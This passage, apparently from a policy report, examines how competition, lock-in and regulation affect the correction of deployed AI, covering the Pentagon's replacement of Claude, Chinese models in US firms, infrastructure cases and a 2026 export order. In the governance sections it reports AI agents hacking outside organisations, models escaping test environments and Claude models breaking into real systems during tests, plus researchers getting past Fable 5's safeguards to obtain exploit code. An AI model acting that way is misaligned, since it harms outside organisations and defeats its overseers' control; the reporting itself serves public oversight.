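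But too little competition exposed the department just as much. Claude had no approved rival on the classified networks for more than a year. Slow security reviews may have prolonged this, since every later supplier had to complete them before competing. Anthropic's own clearance for classified work took 18 months. The reviews may keep unsafe software off the networks, but they also give the first approved company a long head start, much like the early lead in Arthur's account of lock-in.

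Michael later called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He wanted several suppliers on the same terms, partly because the best model changes so often. When the department announced the designation, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, Fortune (2026) reported. Lockheed had an interest in reassuring customers and investors, but its explanation is plausible.

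Rival suppliers also made the replacement possible. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and the department brought in xAI as well. In September Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Six months earlier, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models may have improved since then, but Michael also had reason to praise the suppliers he had chosen.

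One official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of tools for building agents and connecting the government platform to email, so most of the gap may have little to do with the choice of model. Another official had told staff to run all finished work through AI at least once before bringing it in. A rule like this makes the department more dependent on AI as a whole, even though having several suppliers makes it less dependent on each one. Switching between models would not help if they all shared a weakness.

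Competition also gave the government more control over its systems and Anthropic less power to insist on restrictions it considered necessary for safety. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Whether competition made the systems easier to govern depends on whether one trusts the government or the supplier to set the restrictions. The choice of supplier did not settle which restrictions would apply, since OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its own agreement after staff and the public objected.

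The case supports the second part of the causal claim more strongly than the first. Workflows, approvals and habits built around Claude made removal slower and more expensive. It is much less clear that the department adopted Claude early because it feared falling behind a rival, or that it would have built fewer systems around the model if Anthropic had faced less commercial pressure.

### Chinese models in American companies

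A second case, at an earlier stage, is American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on this use. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their warning that removing the models later would take years.

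The chairs called for banning the models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their seven-month investigation examined three companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Airbnb had built models from China's Alibaba into its customer support, and DoorDash had deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had based its own model on one from China's Moonshot AI.

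Competition seems to have driven this adoption more directly than it drove the Pentagon's. Mint reported in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* that the investigation found companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best available. A company that refused them might have had higher costs than its rivals. The chairs also found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance, so a company forced to switch would have to pay more or accept a weaker product. The Pentagon, by contrast, had rival suppliers whose models were good enough to take over.

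Finding every copy would also be difficult. The Pentagon could order its contractors to report where they used Anthropic's products, but no single buyer has that power over American companies, and the chairs reported that the use of Chinese models was hard to track. Companies can download these models, so nobody can end their use by closing an account.

The depth of integration differs between companies. If Airbnb's software sends customers' questions to a model and receives answers, Airbnb may be able to switch models after some testing. Anysphere trained Composer 2 on top of Moonshot's model, so replacing that model would mean repeating much of the training. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But SpaceX, which develops Grok, had bought Cursor in August, so Cursor had a possible replacement within the same group and a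 commercial reason to use it.

The chairs' forecast that removal would take years deserves the same caution as the early forecasts about the Pentagon. The chairs were arguing for immediate restrictions, and a long removal time strengthens that argument. One contractor had expected certification of replacement systems alone to take 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon's removal took seven to eight. However, the Pentagon had a firm deadline, few approved suppliers and the power to order its contractors to comply. Thousands of separate companies without a deadline could easily take longer, especially if their competitors kept using the cheaper models.

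## Whether early deployment in critical infrastructure costs more

Some Pentagon staff went back to searching data by hand while the department replaced Claude. A power grid or an intensive care ward can rarely slow down like that. Both are part of critical infrastructure, the systems, such as electricity, water, transport, health care and finance, whose failure would quickly endanger lives or disrupt an economy. If AI systems are harder to correct there, competitive pressure to deploy them could do more harm.

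An infrastructure operator that adopts an AI system early may run into faults that a later adopter avoids. But a fault in infrastructure may also be expensive to correct no matter when the operator adopted the system, and waiting does not reduce that expense.

### Where operators use AI

Hospitals are adopting AI quickly. Three-quarters of American health systems had deployed at least one AI application by 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, according to *Clinical Domain*, which cites the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare. *The Deployment Has Already Happened*, a newsletter, reports that by January 2026 two-thirds of hospitals using software from Epic, a large American medical records company, had "ambient" AI tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. If one fails, the doctor can type the notes, so the adoption figures include a lot of software that a hospital could drop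 without endangering anyone.

In power stations, waterworks and transport systems, the riskier uses of AI are in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies, gives examples of these uses but no adoption figures. Some local controllers run small models that spot anomalies or balance loads. Other models use a plant's records to predict when a machine will need maintenance, and some suppliers sell devices that predict changes in a power grid's frequency.

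Operators mostly keep large language models in their business networks, away from the machinery. An electricity company can disconnect a chatbot that drafts maintenance schedules without interrupting the power supply, but it would have more trouble removing a model from the controllers that balance the load.

### Why a fault may cost more to correct

Operators often cannot stop a service while they repair it. A water company, for example, can't cut off a city for a week while engineers check a model. But this varies by sector. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. They point out that it led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A stock exchange can close for a few minutes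 with tolerable disruption, which gives people time to find out what went wrong.

Old equipment can also make a model harder to replace. Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, and CISA and its partners warn that older machines often lack standard data formats and computing power. An operator may therefore have to build custom connections for one model and rebuild them for its replacement.

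Each change also needs testing. The agencies advise operators to try an AI system on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic equipment outside the live service, and only then in the live service. A repaired model may have to repeat these steps. The agencies add that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires, and that existing international AI standards mostly concern office computing. Engineers also need longer to find the fault when nobody can explain a model's decision.

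The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. This could make the AI harder to correct later, even if the software never changes.

Finally, many operators may depend on one supplier. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. A fault in a shared product can affect all its users at once, and they would then all need the same engineers. The supplier can also repair the fault for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only if operators can install the repair quickly.

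Competitive pressure may reach infrastructure operators through their suppliers. A water company with a regional monopoly has no competitors, but the firms that sell it pumps and controllers do. The agencies report that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. A utility replacing a worn-out controller could therefore end up with an AI system it did not seek.

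### What the agencies recommend

The guidance of December 2025 covers many of these problems. Its main recommendations on correction are that operators should:

- use established technology where it already meets the need;
- keep a way to return every AI-assisted process to conventional automation or manual control;
- decide in advance how poor an AI system's results must be before they switch to that fallback;
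- limit AI's control over equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions;
- secure the power to disable AI features in their contracts with suppliers;
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI system in their emergency plans.

The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment. They want suppliers to tell operators when they discover that an AI system can give improper advice. They also suggest asking whether a product can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

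Human control is easier to arrange when a model makes recommendations than when it operates equipment. If a model recommends servicing a generator within 30 days, an engineer has time to inspect the generator first, but if the model adjusts the controls directly, a problem can grow before anyone notices. For models with direct control, the agencies recommend safety limits or separate sensors that bring in a person at set points. They also advise training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or machine vibration.

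Keeping old controls as a fallback is voluntary and can be expensive. Suppose AI saves a power company $1 million a year, but keeping the old controls and training people to use them costs $300,000. A rival that scraps its old controls will have lower costs every year until its AI fails. An operator in a competitive market may therefore be tempted to give up its fallback, though a monopoly might also do so to save money.

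The agencies describe what could go wrong but don't estimate how often it does. BP and several security companies contributed to the guidance, which suggests it draws on practical experience. However, the security companies may profit from some of the monitoring it recommends.

### An hour to withdraw an update, days to recover

Withdrawing a faulty update quickly can do little to limit the damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which protects Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and crashed more than eight million devices. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

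Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix the ones that had already crashed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* explains that technicians had to go to each machine, start it in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. If a hospital had 3,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians who each needed 15 minutes per machine, the repairs would take about 38 hours of uninterrupted work.

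CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the update, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include machines that never crashed. If a third of all installations had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that about 9% of the crashed machines were still offline.

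AI that runs on an operator's own equipment could cause the same kind of trouble, because a supplier may be able to withdraw a bad update but not undo its effects. The comparison is weaker for AI that runs on the supplier's servers, because wrong answers from it usually don't stop customers' computers from running.

The CrowdStrike failure is also weak evidence about early adoption. Falcon was an established product, and a hospital that had installed it a month earlier could have had the same crashes as one that had used it for years. The repair took the same steps in a hospital as in an accountant's office, but the hospital was harmed more because of what it could not do while its computers were down.

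### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a better test of early adoption. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had published an independent evaluation. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published one in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

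The Michigan researchers measured how well Epic's model separated patients with sepsis from the rest, using a score called the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At one alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

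Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. There were about 19 false alarms a day over the 319 days of the study. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, they would take up more than three hours of nursing time a day.

Epic disputed the result, objecting that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition but thought the definition was of little use to doctors. Epic had counted sepsis from the moment a doctor responded to it, so the model was credited with detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. Later evaluations at other health systems also found the model performed poorly.

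Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the original across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
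| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| Patients flagged for each one with sepsis | 7 to 14 | 4 to 8 |

The new version was better at every site but still produced many false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when the new version was scored once per hospital stay, but only 0.62 when every prediction was scored. On the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

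The correction also spread slowly. By August 2025, four years after the critical study, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Even the University of Michigan, whose researchers had found the problem, used the original for alerts until it switched to the new version in November 2024.

This delay does not prove that switching was difficult. The four health systems adjusted the new version to their own patients, then changed only the model that triggered the alerts and kept the same clinical routine. Other hospitals may have seen little urgency because their doctors could still diagnose sepsis themselves. However, the researchers could not test both versions without sending alerts to staff, because the health systems depended on the models for patient care.

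Sometimes a hospital could correct the problem without replacing the model. In *AI in healthcare*, Bjarnason quotes press coverage of one health system that had about 30 false alarms for every real case. The tool became useful after the health system sent the alerts to a dedicated team, which decided when to warn the doctors and nurses on the wards.

Of the three comparisons, the sepsis model is the closest to current AI deployments, since it is a predictive model that hospitals adopted before they had independent evidence that it worked. But the pressure to adopt it did not clearly come from competition with other hospitals. Federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates, which gave managers a reason to buy a tool meant to help. Many hospitals also already used Epic's records system.

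### Replacing encryption built into devices

Governments and companies are replacing the encryption that protects most digital communication. The new methods, called post-quantum cryptography, should resist future quantum computers, which could break many current methods. The American standards institute, NIST, finalised the first three standards in August 2024 and has estimated that adopting them across the technology sector could take 10 to 20 years, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*.

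On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency told owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the change immediately. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that both companies moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

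Few infrastructure operators can move that fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency wants large organisations to have a plan for the switch by 2028 and finish it by 2035. Accounts of the American federal deadline differ. Fakti.bg says the goal is to reduce the risk as far as possible by the end of 2030 and complete the change by 2035, while The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order moved the completion deadline from 2035 to 2030. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told the newspaper that critical infrastructure may struggle to move fast enough.

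Hardware is the slowest part. Many devices contain a fixed component that checks whether new software is genuine before installing it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that this component may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If the component is out of date, a software update can't easily solve the problem, so some owners will have to replace the hardware.

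Web traffic has changed much faster. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports that 73% of human traffic on its network has post-quantum protection, little more than two years after NIST finalised the standards. The same kind of correction can therefore take a few years on centrally managed servers and much longer in scattered devices. AI models inside pumps and signals may also be slow to replace because those devices are scattered.

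But replacing an AI model should usually require less coordination than replacing encryption. Two computers must support the same encryption to communicate with it, while a water company can change the model that predicts pump failures without anyone else changing theirs. Premature adoption did not cause the problem with encryption either. DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they found had always existed in the mathematics.

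For long-lived equipment, adopting new technology late can cost as much as adopting it early. An operator that buys a controller today without post-quantum encryption may have to replace it long before it wears out. But early adopters also take a risk. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, and NIST remains confident in them, but a serious flaw would have forced the earliest adopters to replace their equipment again. Security experts therefore recommend systems whose encryption is easy to change. Operators could apply the same principle to AI by buying equipment that lets them change the model without replacing the machine.

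### The case that infrastructure adopts slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people already adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to the difficulty of testing complex models for safety and to rules such as American supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. They add that transport companies have a commercial reason to be careful, because an accident caused by a product immediately damages their reputation.

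If they are right, a race between AI developers does not have to become a race between infrastructure operators. A new model may be on sale within weeks, but a railway takes years to decide whether to use it, and by then other customers will have found many of its faults. CISA's guidance partly fits this view, since it describes AI in industrial control mainly as small predictive models, with large language models used elsewhere.

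The sepsis model is a difficult case for the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of the dangers of complex models, but according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, the original version used a form of logistic regression, an old and fairly simple statistical method. The product still spread to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers had published a test of it. Individual products can therefore be adopted quickly even when new techniques are adopted slowly.

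Regulation of medical AI also has gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews some algorithms that diagnose or treat disease, but not administrative software or many tools that help doctors make decisions (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Suppliers also update models frequently and may change one before researchers finish a clinical trial of it, so the hospital has good evidence about a version it no longer uses.

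Delaying deployment can also harm patients. When the new sepsis model correctly identified a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. Earlier treatment can save lives, though Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. If it does, a hospital that waits several years for perfect evidence will lose patients it could have saved.

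Security is another reason not to delay deployment. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an August 2026 letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their claim that AI already gives defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years". Some signatories sell AI tools for this purpose, but the claim is still reasonable.

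Using AI to search for security flaws also creates less dependence than using it to run equipment. If the search tool fails, a water plant keeps working. An operator could therefore adopt AI early for security searches and wait much longer before letting AI control equipment.

### Early adopters and late adopters

None of the three cases compares early and late adopters in the same sector. The sepsis model comes closest. At the four health systems, the original version flagged roughly twice as many patients for each real case as the new one. A hospital that waited for the new version would have avoided several years of those extra alarms, but also missed any help the original gave.

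All four health systems had used the original version, so the study includes no late adopters. A better study would compare staff time, missed cases, deaths and switching costs over time at hospitals that began with the 2018 version and hospitals that began with the 2022 version. It would also have to account for other differences between the two groups. For example, if large teaching hospitals adopted first, they might have had both sicker patients and more staff to deal with faults.

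An example separates the cost of deploying early from the cost of deploying in critical infrastructure. Suppose a new AI system has six serious faults, and its supplier removes four of them within three years. Each fault the supplier has not yet removed costs an office 1 unit to correct and an infrastructure operator 10 units, including the harm from interrupted service.

| | Cost if it adopts at once | Cost if it waits three years | Cost of being early |
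|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure operator | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Even if both wait, the infrastructure operator's costs are 18 higher than the office's, simply because it is in infrastructure. Adopting early adds another 40 to the operator's costs, ten times what it adds to the office's, although both encounter the same faults. CrowdStrike and the encryption change are evidence that each correction costs more in infrastructure. The sepsis model is evidence that early versions can have more faults.

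Waiting is still the wrong choice if the system is useful enough. Waiting three years saves the operator 40, but if the system would have prevented failures worth 15 a year, the operator loses 45. If those failures were worth only 10 a year, the operator would lose 30, so waiting would be better.

The example also assumes that other users find the faults in the meantime. If every operator waits, the supplier may learn very little, as in Choi and colleagues' model of firms that each want a rival to go first. Silent testing can help operators learn how accurate a model is before anyone relies on it. A hospital can run a sepsis model on its own patients without showing doctors the results, then check which patients developed sepsis. This works less well for a model that controls equipment, because the operator cannot see how a pump would have responded to commands it never received.

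## Whether outside authorities can stop or change a deployed system

CISA and its partners can advise infrastructure operators to keep a way to switch AI off, but cannot require it. A government needs legal power, and officials willing to use it, to stop a system that its supplier wants to keep selling. How officials have acted is better evidence of governability than what the rules allow. In the clearest case, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models in June 2026, three days after their release.

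### The June 2026 export order

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations, for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Its older models stayed available.

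The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

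The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known.

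Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

The order led Anthropic to change Fable 5 slightly and to change how it would release later models. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards.

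The gain in safety is harder to establish. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

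### A strong effect from an improvised power

The order took effect within hours and reached every user of both models. Few corrections have been as fast or as complete, but customers lost a product they had just begun to use. The order worked only because Anthropic hosted the models and obeyed, and an American export order could not have switched off Kimi K2.7.

The government's legal authority for its action is much less certain. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited companies to show the government new models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the Commerce Department then imposed the mandatory licensing that the order had ruled out.

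The legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Users of Fable 5 receive answers from the model but never its weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

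The government's best reply may be that a foreign developer can train its own model on another model's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

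No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The procedure was also improvised. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He said the government had assessed the risk itself, but its letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Without a published standard, a developer cannot know what it must fix before release, and officials can favour one competitor over another.

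Anthropic may have cooperated for commercial as well as legal reasons. Bove points out that the company was racing OpenAI to go public, and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the offering. Competition between the two companies may therefore have made Anthropic easier to govern. The government also gained influence over other developers. According to DW, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary scheme.

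The government thus had strong practical control over an American company's hosted model, but a company with less to lose might have fought the order and won. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Such a process would take longer than sending a letter, but its decisions would be harder for companies to overturn.

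### Europe's slower route

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

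The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions that technical standards, which companies need in order to show that they comply, were prepared late. Competition also played some part in the politics. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister who announced the final approval called the change a step towards "a more competitive European Union". It isn't possible to tell how much each reason mattered. Employers and banks have 16 more months to build these systems into their work before the duties apply.

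The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

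The office has so far mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

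By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Commission has not announced any order to change or withdraw a model.

An authority with clear legal power and good evidence of a fault may still hesitate to act because another government might retaliate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

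### State laws, a voluntary accord and a lawsuit

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish required documents, make false statements about compliance or fail to report incidents, according to the National Law Review. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

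The first public dispute over the law came within weeks. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The maximum penalty for one violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so damage to its reputation might matter more.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought the original duties were too broad and vague. The amended version is closer to California's law but also lets New York's financial regulator write and enforce further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power could let the state respond to new faults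 without passing another law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could give the government better information, but the Accord does not oblige a company to change a model if an auditor objects.

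Courts can issue binding orders, but usually only after a long dispute. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported that month. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Even if they win, models already in use might stay in service.

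| Means | Is it binding? | Known change to a live system |
|---|---|---|
| US export order | Yes, while it lasted, but no court ruled on its legality | Two models switched off, one returned with a new filter |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, and enforceable since August 2026 | None |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | None |
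| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None |
| White House Accord | No | None |
| Lawsuit to halt development | Only if a court grants an order | None |

Of the powers in the table, only the improvised one has visibly changed a deployed model. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the others are less than a year old or have not yet taken effect. Rules can also work without an authority issuing an order if companies fix faults in advance to avoid a penalty, which outsiders would rarely see.

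### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given this access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

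OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could do more harm than a redaction if customers build a model into their software before they can read about its faults.

These evaluators could help authorities learn about problems sooner. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the incident that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the problem led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, where it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations'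 systems.

An evaluator who finds a fault still cannot make the company fix it. Bank examiners act for a regulator that has legal power over the bank, while METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement and became binding only later, so these arrangements might develop the same way.

### What wide deployment does to an authority's power

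Customers can become dependent on a model quickly. Fable 5 had been available for about three days when the government stopped it, but Legion claimed that each further day without it disrupted the company's product and operations (Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*). Legion had reason to emphasise the harm, since it was asking a court to lift the order. But the government first restored Mythos 5 to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that it saw harm in leaving them without it.

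This dependence can deter an authority from suspending a faulty model. Suppose the model takes 18 days to repair and would do $50 million of harm in that time, and that suspending it costs each business that relies on it $1,000 a day. If 1,000 businesses rely on it, the suspension costs $18 million, less than the harm it prevents. If 10,000 do, the suspension costs $180 million, and the authority would do better to leave the model running during the repair.

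Competition can reverse that result. If the 10,000 businesses can avoid 80% of their losses by switching to a rival model, the suspension costs $36 million and becomes worthwhile again. But if the rival's model has the same fault, an authority would have to act against every supplier at once, because suspending one model would achieve little. Anthropic made a similar objection in June.

Wide use also means more people will lobby against a restriction. In July 2026, when Washington was discussing a ban on open-weight models, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter opposing it that more than 100 companies signed, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The companies may be right that open models benefit the country, but many also had money at stake.

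On the other hand, wide use makes some harms hard to ignore. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X after people used Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The scandal led the EU to ban AI systems that produce such images, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban took effect on 2 December. The amending law that introduced it also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Legislators acted within a year on a harm that voters easily understood, but delayed rules against less visible harms, such as a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants.

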